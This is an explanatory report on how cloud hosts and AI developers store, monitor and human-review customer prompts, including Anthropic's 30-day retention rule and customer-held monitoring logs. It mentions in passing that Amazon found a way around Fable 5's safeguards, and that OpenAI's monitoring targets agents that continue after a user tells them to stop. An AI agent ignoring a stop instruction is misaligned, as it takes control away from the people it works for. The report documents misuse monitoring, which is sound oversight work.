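Microsoft sells AI models through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. It sells some directly, including OpenAI's, and monitors how customers use those. As of May 2026, Microsoft checks prompts and responses for harmful content in real time and filters them according to set thresholds. In a separate process called abuse monitoring, its software and staff look for signs that a customer is breaking Microsoft's code of conduct.

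Microsoft's most detailed description of this process dates from July 2025. Software classifies the content of prompts and responses and looks for patterns of use that suggest abuse. Microsoft may then bring in a further review "to make an extra judgment". An authorised employee reads the flagged text and confirms or corrects the software's decision, following guidelines Microsoft set in advance. If the abusive behaviour passes a threshold, Microsoft notifies the customer and can take action.

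Microsoft lets reviewers open this text only from locked-down computers called secure access workstations, and only after a team manager grants what it calls just-in-time approval. When a customer deploys an Azure OpenAI resource in the European Economic Area (EEA), the reviewers are also in the EEA. These controls should prevent employees from browsing customers' prompts out of curiosity. However, the approving manager works for Microsoft, so the customer can't veto a review.

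Under Microsoft's terms, as quoted by eDiscovery Today (2024), customers' prompts and completions are not available to OpenAI. The quotation is from March 2024, so a customer should compare it with its own contract. The article reports that Casey Flaherty had assumed buying AI from Microsoft was like buying cloud storage from it. After reading the fine print, he wrote, "I was wrong." A company that chooses Microsoft to keep its documents away from OpenAI can easily overlook Microsoft's own reviewers.

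### Turning Microsoft's storage off

Only customers with a Microsoft account team can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which excludes smaller customers who buy online without one. If Microsoft approves the application, it turns off storage for abuse monitoring and its employees no longer review the customer's prompts.

An approved customer can check that storage is off by opening the resource's overview page in the Azure portal, selecting the JSON view, and looking for an attribute called ContentLogging. According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that wrote a guide to the procedure for life sciences companies, the value "false" appears only when storage is off. If the attribute is missing, monitoring is still active, though an administrator could easily conclude that it is off.

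Modified monitoring also removes a check on the software's mistakes, because human reviewers correct wrong classifications. If a security firm opts out of human review, Microsoft has less information to tell the firm apart from an attacker.

### Claude in Foundry has a different reader

Foundry also offers Anthropic's Claude models, but Microsoft says that Anthropic runs the inference for them and is the data processor. Microsoft is the processor for models that it hosts and offers as "serverless" APIs. A developer who switches from GPT to Claude within one Foundry account therefore changes which company is responsible for the text.

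Customers choose between two hosting options, which Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* calls "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". With the Azure option, Microsoft's infrastructure receives the request and runs the model on its own chips. With the Anthropic option, Anthropic's infrastructure does both and may process the data outside Azure, as Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports. Anthropic is the seller and operator in both cases.

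The Azure option therefore determines where the model runs, but Anthropic's staff may still read some of the text. According to InfoQ (2026), automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's trust and safety team, and that content can then leave Azure. InfoQ also quotes a Reddit commenter who works with Dutch financial companies and says a client, a large bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry for this reason. The comment is anonymous and cannot be verified, but a bank could reasonably take that position. As of July 2026, customers could keep processing within a US zone but not within a European one.

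ZDR is available for Claude in Foundry, but not alongside Anthropic's most capable models. A customer sets retention for a whole Azure subscription, the unit in which Microsoft groups and bills a customer's services. Anthropic's *Covered Models* rules out ZDR in any subscription where someone can access a Covered Model. To try Fable 5.2 and keep ZDR for its older Claude models, a company has to create a second subscription for Fable 5.2.

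### Bedrock before June 2026

As of April 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) still did not store Bedrock customers' inputs and outputs or share them with model developers. It ran automated abuse detection, but no person had access to the text. A law firm could use Claude on Bedrock without anyone at Amazon or Anthropic being able to read its prompts.

AWS has not changed its retention rules for Claude models released before Fable 5. The main exception is that if AWS's software detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, AWS may store the image, have someone review it, and report it to the authorities.

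### The June setting that sent prompts to Anthropic

When AWS began offering Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock on June 9, 2026, Anthropic newly required 30 days' retention and human review so that it could look for misuse across many requests. Before calling the model, customers had to set their data retention mode to "provider_data_share", which allowed AWS to pass their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS warned them that their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

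According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), the model accepted only one mode, so customers could not choose a milder setting. A company that did not want Anthropic to have its prompts had to use an older model.

AWS left sharing off until the customer turned it on. At launch, customers could do this only through the API, because AWS's web console had no control for it. Until they did, Bedrock blocked requests to Fable 5 and returned an error. This protected customers from giving up ZDR by accident, which can happen on Anthropic's own platform.

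But "the customer" could be a single team. Suppose a bank had set its whole AWS account to "none", the mode that forbids storage, and one team had set its own project to "provider_data_share" to try Fable 5. Under the June rules, a project's setting overrode the account's, so the team's Fable 5 prompts would have gone to Anthropic. The bank could have prevented this with an access policy that forbade every mode except "none", and AWS published a sample policy that did this. AWS's current rules work the same way.

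Because the setting is only an upper limit, AWS would not have sent Anthropic the same team's prompts to Claude Opus 4.8.

When Fable 5's safety software declined a request, such as one about a cyberattack, Opus 4.8 could answer instead, and AWS therefore did not retain that answer or share it with Anthropic. Anthropic would presumably still have received the original prompt, which had already gone to Fable 5. However, according to another passage in AWS's documentation, AWS did retain Opus 4.8's data. By November 23, AWS listed Opus 4.8 as a model for which it retains no data.

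### Amazon's reviewers replace Anthropic's

By September 1, 2026, when Fable 5.1 came out, AWS had stopped requiring customers to share text with Anthropic. AWS's announcement of the model that day describes a mode called "aws_review", in which AWS retains prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and Amazon personnel carry out the human review. Anthropic still requires the review but does not receive the text.

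AWS has not said why or exactly when it made this change. As of August, two months after announcing that Fable 5 prompts would go to Anthropic, AWS was promising on a product page that Bedrock never shares customers' data with model developers. That promise was true again if AWS had already ended the sharing by then; otherwise, it contradicted the company's own announcement.

Customers who chose the June setting can keep it, and AWS treats it like "aws_review". AWS recommends switching anyway. Customers who don't switch have still given permission for their text to go to Anthropic.

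AWS describes the extent of human review in two ways. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that software analyses all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic and that people may review only what a classifier flags. But on its retention settings page, AWS reserves the right to review the text of "any request". A cautious customer should assume the broader wording applies.

The stored copy may also end up in another country. Bedrock can send a request to whichever AWS region has capacity, and AWS then stores the text in the region that processed it. On September 1, customers could reach Fable 5.1 only through a US pool of regions or a global one. A European company that used the global pool could therefore have its prompts stored outside Europe for up to 30 days.

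Some customers can avoid storage altogether. AWS and the model's developer together consider zero data retention (ZDR) for each account and model. Customers who qualify for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program have ZDR for Fable 5 and 5.1 through December 31, 2026.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic still holds the log when a customer buys Fable 5.1 through Claude Platform on AWS, and it handles the retained data under the same controls as on its own API.

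Moving the review to Amazon means fewer companies hold the text, but it also divides the evidence of misuse. If an attacker runs half of an operation through a Bedrock account and half through an Anthropic account, Amazon and Anthropic can each compare only the requests in their own logs. Unless they exchange alerts, each may see too little to recognise the attack.

### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

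AWS treats OpenAI's models differently from Fable 5. For most of them, it retains only the traffic that its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, analyses it with software, and does not share the text with OpenAI. AWS mentions human review only for Anthropic's models and for suspected child abuse images. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt from this storage, and eligible customers can ask AWS for full ZDR for OpenAI's other models.

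By default, AWS keeps less for abuse detection than OpenAI, which logs nearly all API traffic for 30 days. But if a customer uses Bedrock's version of the Responses API, AWS may also keep responses for the customer to retrieve later, because the "store" parameter is true by default. Setting it to false does not guarantee ZDR, because AWS may still retain text the customer can't retrieve, for safety review. Only the mode "none" rules out storage.

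### Google's logs for ordinary Gemini models

Google Cloud has three sets of rules, and the strictest apply to other companies' models. For most of its own Gemini models, Google runs classifiers over the traffic and logs prompts only if they detect suspicious activity that needs further investigation. As of November 23, 2026, Google Cloud keeps these prompts for up to 90 days in the region the customer chose. Authorised Google employees may read the prompts and ask the customer to explain them. Google may suspend the customer's access if the customer doesn't deal with the problem.

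Google does not encrypt these logs with the customer's own keys, even if the customer uses them elsewhere in Google Cloud. The customer therefore can't make a logged prompt unreadable by withdrawing its key.

Whether Google logs prompts depends on the customer's type of contract. A start-up that accepted Google's online terms is subject to prompt logging, while a bank that signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement is exempt by default. If employees at both send the same suspicious prompt to Gemini, Google may store and read only the start-up's.

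In August 2026, the start-up could have asked for an exception through a form Google Cloud offered its customers, and Google promised not to store prompts for approved accounts. By November 23, Google had removed the form from the page and listed no replacement for ordinary Gemini models. Google may still grant exceptions privately, but a new customer can't count on getting one.

### A 30-day log that Google counts as zero retention

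Google applies a second set of rules to what it calls Google Frontier Models, a category that includes only Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) as of November 2026. For this model, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days, whether or not they look suspicious. It stores the logs in the customer's cloud environment.

Google's software also turns the text into "anonymized shingles" and analyses patterns of use. The term "shingles" usually refers to short, overlapping runs of words, which let software find similar texts without comparing whole documents. A method like this could reveal a user who keeps rewording the same refused request.

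Google's staff may review flagged prompts from customers on the online terms. Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt from human review. Google considers that their logs "adhere to ZDR standards" (zero data retention) because of this exemption and because the logs stay in the customer's environment. But Google's software still writes the text to storage and reads it there, so a company whose own policy forbids stored copies would break that policy by using the model.

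### Other developers' models on Google Cloud

The third set of rules covers "Advanced AI", Google's name for the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It includes all versions of Claude Mythos and Fable, and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families. Google logs every prompt and response for these models and keeps the logs for up to 30 days.

A customer agrees to this by accepting Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, a short contract amendment that Google last changed on July 30, 2026. The customer instructs Google to store the text outside the customer's account and to review it with software or, "as necessary", with authorised staff. Under the May 27 version, Google could store the text for up to 60 days, twice the current limit.

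The instruction applies whatever the customer chose earlier. The bank with a Master Agreement can therefore use ordinary Gemini models without prompt logging, but Google logs the same document if the bank sends it to one of OpenAI's Sol models.

One person can accept the addendum for a whole project, and the acceptance also covers models that Google later adds to the category. If an engineer accepts it to test Fable 5.1, Google can then log the prompts of colleagues who use GPT-6.2 Astra in the same project, without asking them. Google gives 30 days' notice before it adds a feature that is already on general release. Administrators can control this by not giving ordinary users permission to accept the addendum.

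For OpenAI's models, OpenAI decides whether a Google customer gets ZDR, even if the customer has no contract with OpenAI for API access. Google's account team sends the customer's request to OpenAI, and Google turns off the log for a project only after OpenAI approves it. The project then no longer needs the addendum, and the model's page in the Google Cloud console shows a banner confirming that ZDR is active.

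Google gives two accounts of where it stores the logs of OpenAI's models. In its general rules for Advanced AI, it promises to use the region the customer selected. But on its ZDR page, as of November 29, it says it stores these logs in Google-owned storage in the United States. The second statement is later and more specific, so a European customer should expect US storage unless Google confirms otherwise in writing.

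### Whether Anthropic receives prompts from Google Cloud

As of November 23, Google still required customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their text with Anthropic. According to Google's documentation from July, the customer accepts the addendum and then sends a command that names Anthropic as the recipient. From then on, Google Cloud shares the logged prompts and responses with Anthropic's trust and safety team in real time, in a form that the customer can't alter.

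Google blocks the sharing by default if a project is protected by VPC Service Controls, which are meant to stop data from leaving a customer's cloud environment. The customer can't remove the block itself and has to file a support request. That would give the security team that set up the controls a chance to object before any text left.

Anthropic, however, says in its October guidance on Covered Models that data retained on Google Cloud "stays in GCP" (Google Cloud Platform). Both statements could be true if Anthropic's team examines the text without keeping a copy, but neither company says so. Google's rule names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Google may not have updated it since June for the 5.1 and 5.2 models.

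Some evidence suggests that developers do have access. In August, Google wrote that it used automated tools to analyse the logs of Advanced AI models. By November, it had changed "Google" to "Google and Model Providers" in that statement. The new wording covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, although it refers to software, not staff. Until Google explains the change, a customer should treat the developer as a possible reader of these logs.

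This applies only to the "Google managed" version of Claude. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends that customers keep at least the last 30 days of their own logs to help them investigate possible misuse. Google provides an optional feature that writes prompts and responses to a database table in the customer's account. A customer that follows this advice creates another copy of its prompts and responses, which its own administrators can read.

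### Other text that Google stores

Turning off abuse logging does not give a Google customer ZDR, because several other features store text for their own reasons:

- When a model uses Google Search to support its answers, Google keeps the search queries and related context for up to three days. With Google Maps, it keeps prompts, context and output for 30 days. Customers can't turn off either kind of storage while using the feature.
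- The Interactions API, which handles conversations with several turns, stores prompts and responses unless the customer sets "store" to false.
- The Deep Research agent stores prompts and search results for seven days, unless the customer deletes them sooner.
- For many Gemini models, Google may write a numerical form of the input to disk for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. Customers can turn this off for each project.

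The cache is the easiest of these to miss because Google turns it on by default. Even if a bank is exempt from abuse logging and has chosen no feature that stores text, Google's disks could still hold data derived from its prompts.

### Government clouds

AWS (2026) made Fable 5.1 available on September 1 in GovCloud (US), a separate group of AWS regions for government agencies and regulated industries. The rules for Covered Models apply there too, so AWS retains prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its personnel may review them. Anthropic receives none of this text, so if an agency's employee misused the model, or an AI agent there went beyond its instructions, AWS or the agency would have to notice and tell Anthropic.

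### Comparison of the hosts

The table gives the default position for each host's main groups of models. It covers only abuse monitoring, and leaves out both suspected child abuse images and any text that a product feature stores. The Amazon and Google entries date from November 2026, and the Microsoft entries range from March 2024 to November 2026.

| Host and models | Default storage | Human reader | Access by the model developer | Opt-out |
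|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: models it sells directly, including OpenAI's | On | Microsoft employees, for flagged text | None for OpenAI, under Microsoft's 2024 terms | Modified abuse monitoring, for approved customers with an account team |
| Microsoft: Claude in Foundry | 30 days for Covered Models | Anthropic's reviewers, for flagged text | Yes | ZDR, in a subscription without Covered Models |
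| Amazon Bedrock: Claude models older than Fable 5 | None | None | None | Not needed |
| Amazon Bedrock: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All text, up to 30 days | Amazon employees | None | ZDR for eligible customers |
| Amazon Bedrock: most OpenAI models | Flagged text, up to 30 days | None mentioned | None | ZDR on request, for eligible customers |
| Google Cloud: most Gemini models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google employees | Google is the developer | Master Agreement |
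| Google Cloud: OpenAI's flagship models | All text, up to 30 days | Google employees | OpenAI's software may analyse logs | ZDR for each project, if OpenAI approves |
| Google Cloud: Claude Fable 5 | All text, up to 30 days | Google employees and Anthropic's safety team | Yes, according to Google; Anthropic says the data stay in Google Cloud | ZDR for eligible customers |

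## Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and began requiring that every prompt sent to them and every output be stored for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, which bar Anthropic from keeping their prompts and outputs, also had to accept the storage to use the new models.

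### What the rule covers

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to anyone, with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and offers Mythos 5 only to approved partners. Anthropic defines a Covered Model as one whose capabilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, substantially exceed those of earlier models and would raise the risk from misuse. The definition refers to capability thresholds but doesn't specify them, so customers can't tell in advance whether the next model will qualify. By November 2026, the list of Covered Models had six entries: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

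According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule affected only organisations that had ZDR, whether they bought access from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Anthropic's reason for the rule was that some attacks show up only across many requests.

### Who may read the stored text, and for how long

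On launch day, Anthropic promised that its employees could open a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would read these conversations in a tool that blocked copying and downloading. A tamper-proof log would record each time they opened one.

By July, Anthropic had loosened this wording. It still promised approved reviewers and a tamper-proof log, and it added that no employee could read stored conversations by default. But it now listed flagged content as just one example of when a review could happen, and the harm no longer had to be serious. It had also dropped the sentence about the tool. Anthropic's practice may not have changed, but its published promise to customers is weaker than it was in June.

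The customer also has to trust Anthropic to keep the access log. Eligible organisations can add audit logs that show them this access, and can encrypt the stored text with their own keys. Anthropic does not promise either option to other customers.

Anthropic keeps text for at least 30 days. In June, it could keep text longer only for a safety investigation or if the law required it. Since July, a flag from its automated systems has also been enough, and Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. If the systems wrongly flag a security firm's legitimate test, the text could be stored for two years instead of 30 days. Anthropic describes such cases as rare but gives no figure.

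ZDR customers' agreements already let Anthropic keep text when needed to combat misuse. The rule mainly affected text that no system had flagged, which Anthropic would previously have discarded.

### Microsoft, analysts and regulated customers

Microsoft offered Fable 5 to its customers immediately but not to its own employees. The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported on June 10, citing unnamed sources, that the model was missing from the internal version of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Employees could still use the other Claude models, which ran under ZDR. Reuters reported that Microsoft told employees its lawyers were evaluating the new requirements.

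Microsoft's concern was partly about competition. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reports that Microsoft feared a rival could see customer data or company secrets during an investigation of flagged text. Zero data retention (ZDR) would not have fully removed that risk, since Anthropic could keep flagged text anyway, but storing text for 30 days gives Anthropic's software more to flag.

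Customers had little time to try Fable 5 before they judged its terms. According to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12 to comply with a US government order, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. InfoQ reports that the order came after Amazon's security team found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and warned the White House. The order was unrelated to data retention.

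Analysts focused on customers who had negotiated ZDR. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) told companies that the rule overrode their agreements and that they could not opt out. Aragon Research's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Stringent Guardrails* argued that companies would now have to put a supplier's risks ahead of its newest features. JetStream Security warned lawyers, doctors and banks to be aware of the change before sending the models another sensitive document.

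Anthropic's launch-day page also quoted two supporters, the security chiefs of the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe. Anthropic chose these quotations, so they are weak evidence of what customers in general think. Even Stripe seems to have preferred another arrangement, since in September it welcomed a planned system that would let it use the models while keeping the logs in its own AWS account.

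In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero ...". It also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. OpenAI did not, and that month it previewed its own way of combining ZDR with misuse detection. A day later, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said that Anthropic was working with more than 100 customers on monitoring that would run on their infrastructure, The Stack reported. Anthropic is very unlikely to have designed this with more than 100 customers in a day, so OpenAI's preview probably affected when Anthropic disclosed the plan more than the plan itself.

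On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the log themselves. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with data retention. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, said the new system gave the bank what it had asked for, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

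Anthropic kept 30-day retention as the default, and it offers health-care customers several ways to use the models with retention on. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore goes too far in calling the change a reversal and in reporting that banks, health-care providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models.

### Did Anthropic break its ZDR agreements?

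Anthropic would have broken an agreement if it had promised not to store a customer's text, the promise covered new models, and it stored the text without the customer's consent.

In June, Anthropic described ZDR as an arrangement for some approved API customers, under which it did not store inputs or outputs "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse". The words "where needed" fit storing text from a suspicious account much better than storing all traffic to a model. If the exception allowed the 30-day rule simply because Anthropic keeps the text to combat misuse, it would also allow Anthropic to store everything from every ZDR customer, and the promise would be meaningless. Anthropic doesn't seem to have relied on the exception, since by September 2 it had added a separate statement to its description of ZDR that Covered Models require retention.

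Customers could also reasonably argue that the promise extended to new models, because Anthropic described the scope of ZDR by product, such as eligible APIs, and Fable 5 was a new model on the same API. However, that description was a public summary, and a customer's signed agreement may have been worded differently.

The case for a breach is weakest on consent. If an organisation with ZDR sends a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's API returns an error. Before the organisation can use the model, an administrator must choose a workspace (a subdivision of its API account), select 30-day retention and accept a set of terms. Retention starts only then. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* describes this procedure for customers who lack special authorisation to use the models with ZDR.

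Companies that resold the model also asked for consent. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, left Fable 5 off for its business customers and treated an administrator's enabling it as acknowledgement of the data retention. In July, GitHub announced that it would turn on new models by default, but GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) excludes Fable 5 because GitHub's data retention agreement does not cover it. Microsoft's office software had the same kind of switch, according to Microsoft's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*.

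Customers who accepted the terms therefore agreed to the storage. Anthropic's refusal to offer Fable 5 with ZDR would be a breach only if it had promised access to future models on the old terms. Forrester is right that customers could not use Fable 5 and opt out of retention, but they could decline the model and have nothing stored, and their agreements still protected what they sent to older models.

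Disputes could still arise over who gave the consent. An engineer with administrator rights might accept the terms even though the company's contract requires a lawyer to sign any change. The decision can also affect colleagues who never use Fable 5. Anthropic treats workspaces like Azure subscriptions, so those colleagues' prompts to older models in the same workspace would apparently lose ZDR too, unless the company creates a separate workspace for Fable 5.

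### What a customer gave up by declining

ZDR customers could use earlier Claude models without having their data stored, and many presumably expected the same for the next one. A customer can lose this benefit without a breach of contract, and how much it loses depends on the quality of the models it can still use without storage.

In June, GitHub found in its own tests that Fable 5 did equivalent coding work with fewer tool calls and less text than earlier Opus models, so companies that declined it gave up that efficiency. But by September 1, Anthropic also had Claude Opus 5, which is not a Covered Model. On the seven benchmarks in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5 on five and was at most 1.2 percentage points behind on the other two. A company that refused the 30-day rule could by then get similar or better performance from a model it could use with ZDR.

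Fable 5.1 changed this again:

| Test | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research with tools (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 29.0% | 24.7% | 52.6% |
| Coding (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 52.3% | 42.0% | 55.8% |
| Coding (CursorBench 3.2.0) | 70.0% | 70.5% | 73.4% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 26.9% | 17.1% | 31.4% |

These are Anthropic's own figures. They probably understate what the Fable models can do, because Anthropic tested them with safeguards on. When a safeguard intervened, the model scored zero or an Opus model did the task instead. But customers get the same safeguards, so the scores are a fair guide to what they would lose.

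From September, a research company would have given up a lot by declining Fable 5.1, more than a software company would have. Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR for Fable 5.1 from the day it came out, so only customers who did not qualify had to choose between the model and ZDR.

### Promises to clients and suppliers

Anthropic's terms are an agreement between Anthropic and its customer, but the customer may have made conflicting promises to other people. Suppose a law firm has told its clients that no outside company will store their documents. The firm turns on Fable 5, accepts the terms and uploads a client's merger agreement. Anthropic then stores the document for 30 days, as the terms say, and the firm has broken its promise to the client.

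Notices about subprocessors raise the same problem. Customers told Anthropic that whenever they add a company that holds their data, they have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. A firm that already lists Anthropic might still need to send a new notice if the old one described processing without storage. The change was bigger for companies that used Bedrock in June, because Anthropic had not previously received their text.

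Regulated customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Their own staff have the training and clearance to review this material. A bank can agree to let Anthropic's reviewers see flagged text, but it must still follow its regulator's rules.

The rule can also affect a company that hasn't accepted it. Forrester warned that any software supplier could turn on Fable 5 before its customers had assessed the model. Suppose a bank has ZDR with Anthropic and also buys a contract-checking tool from a supplier that uses Claude through its own account. If the supplier turns on Fable 5 in that account, Anthropic will store the bank's contracts for 30 days. The bank's ZDR agreement doesn't cover these requests because they come from the supplier's account, so the bank's protection depends on what the supplier promised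 it.

### Patient data

US health-care organisations sign a business associate agreement with companies that handle patient data for them. Anthropic's agreement does not require ZDR. It covers the API and several other products if the customer uses Anthropic's configurations for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The table shows the main options as of October 24, 2026, from Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*.

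| Product and configuration | Does the agreement cover it? | Can it use Covered Models? |
|---|---|---|
| API with the HIPAA configuration | Yes | Yes |
| Regular API with ZDR | Yes | No |
| Regular API without ZDR | No | Yes |
| Chat on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code with ZDR | Yes | No |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, with the HIPAA configuration | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code without ZDR or the HIPAA configuration | No | Yes |

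A hospital can therefore use Fable 5 for patient data, but it can easily make a mistake in setting it up. For example, its programmers might use Claude Code with ZDR, which the agreement covers. To give them Fable 5, an administrator has Anthropic remove ZDR but does not apply the HIPAA configuration. The programmers can now use the model, but the agreement no longer covers Claude Code, and any patient record they open with it goes to Anthropic without that protection. Anthropic makes the customer responsible for sending patient data only through covered products.

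The hospital also can't have ZDR and the HIPAA configuration in the same API organisation, so it has to set up two organisations if it wants both. An administrator can't turn the HIPAA configuration off later.

### The position in late November 2026

As of November 24, 2026, Anthropic still requires data from all six Covered Models to be retained for at least 30 days by default. These include Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on November 9. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 billiger, Claude Data kommt ungefragt* that Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1, but Anthropic stores just as much of its data.

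Eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR for a limited time. This option excludes the Mythos models, for which a customer would need Anthropic's express authorisation. Anthropic or the cloud host contacts qualifying organisations, and others can apply through a form, but Anthropic does not publish the criteria.

The option covers only a customer's internal business applications. A bank could use it for an assistant that helps its analysts, but apparently not for a chatbot that serves its account holders. Some companies that build products on Claude, including GitHub, can offer the option to their own eligible customers if Anthropic agrees.

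Anthropic may change or withdraw the option, including in response to misuse, so a company that builds a system around ZDR for Fable 5.2 cannot be sure the arrangement will last. GitHub (2026) told its customers in September that the exemption would end at the end of the year, and that they would then need Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to keep using Fable 5 and 5.1. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that those safeguards entered public beta only in late November. That leaves GitHub's customers about five weeks to switch.

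## Logs held by the customer and read by the provider's software

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which GitHub's customers have until the end of the year to adopt, can move stored prompts and outputs from Anthropic to the customer. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar. In both, the provider's employees can't open the log, but software compares the requests in it and alerts the customer if it finds possible misuse.

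OpenAI previewed its system on August 19, 2026, and promised a technical white paper for September, the month the rollout began. EFS entered public beta in late November. Both companies' announcements omitted some details that a bank's security team would want, such as how far back the software looks.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

If a customer has zero data retention (ZDR), its prompts and responses stay on infrastructure the customer controls, where Private Safety Processing can examine related requests together. OpenAI wants to catch people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, accounts that work together, and agents that continue after a user has told them to stop.

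In August, OpenAI was also developing an option in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's employees would have no copy of the keys. OpenAI did not explain how its software would get a key to search the text, or whose machines the software would run on.

If the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only a category and a severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. Its employees still don't see the content, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. The customer investigates in its own systems and can send OpenAI some of the text to appeal, explain legitimate work or help investigate confirmed abuse.

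### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

EFS has three options that a customer turns on separately: storage in its own cloud account, its own encryption keys, and fully automated review. Anthropic may therefore still store the text of a company that says it uses EFS. If a bank turned on only automated review, Anthropic's employees would no longer read flagged prompts, but Anthropic would presumably still keep all of them for 30 days.

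Suppose the bank turns on all three. Its prompts and outputs are stored in its own account with a cloud company, and the bank decides who may open them and records each access. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the text reaches the customer's storage. This implies that one of them holds a copy until then, but Anthropic has not said for how long, or what happens if the bank's storage is unavailable.

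Software then analyses what Anthropic calls a "rolling window" of traffic, in which the oldest requests drop out as new ones arrive. It looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a customer's credentials.

Anthropic has not said where this software runs when Anthropic operates it. However, it warns customers that their cloud provider may charge them for data egress (moving data out of the cloud provider's network). Anthropic therefore seems to expect its software to read at least some of the text outside the customer's cloud.

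When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team can collect the case from its cloud storage or through an API, and add it to the system that holds the bank's other security alerts. To see what happened, someone at the bank has to look up the requests in the bank's log.

Anthropic says these flags go directly to the customer and that none of its employees need to review them. It has not said whether it also receives a copy of the flags. Anthropic keeps classifier results for its ordinary ZDR customers, so it may keep something similar here. If it doesn't, it could have trouble knowing which accounts to suspend.

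Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns companies that applying for EFS does not guarantee access.

### The versions that Amazon and Google run

Amazon operates the safeguards for Claude on Bedrock, and Google operates them for the "Google managed" version of Claude. Pogorelec reports that in both cases all the data stays in the cloud company's environment. Anthropic operates the safeguards for Claude Platform on AWS, as it does for its own API. Microsoft Foundry did not yet support EFS as of November 25.

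The Google version would end the sharing of Fable 5 prompts with Anthropic, but on November 23 Google Cloud still listed that sharing as a requirement. It also stated that it does not encrypt its logs of Fable prompts with customers' keys. A company that wants EFS through Google should get written confirmation that neither policy applies to it.

Eligible customers have temporary zero data retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 until December 31, 2026. Amazon Web Services (AWS) will then start retaining all their traffic to these models for up to 30 days for "automated offline abuse detection". "Offline" means that the check runs separately from the request, so it may reveal an attack in progress but would not block the request that completed the pattern. In documentation written before the beta, AWS described the customer's own keys and storage as planned additions to this retention arrangement.

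A bank that forbids every Bedrock retention mode except "none" could lose access to Fable 5 on January 1, unless AWS counts storage in the bank's own account as "none".

Google's log for its cyber-permissive Gemini model is also in the customer's cloud environment, and Google doesn't charge for the storage. Unlike EFS, the log doesn't use the customer's keys.

The table describes Private Safety Processing as of August 2026 and EFS as of November 2026, with all three EFS options on.

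| | Private Safety Processing | EFS run by Anthropic | EFS run by Amazon or Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Customer's infrastructure; OpenAI's in an option under development | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Who runs the software that reads it | OpenAI; location not published | Anthropic; location not published | The cloud company, in its own environment |
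| How far back it looks | Not published | A rolling window of unpublished length | Apparently up to 30 days at Amazon; not published for Google |
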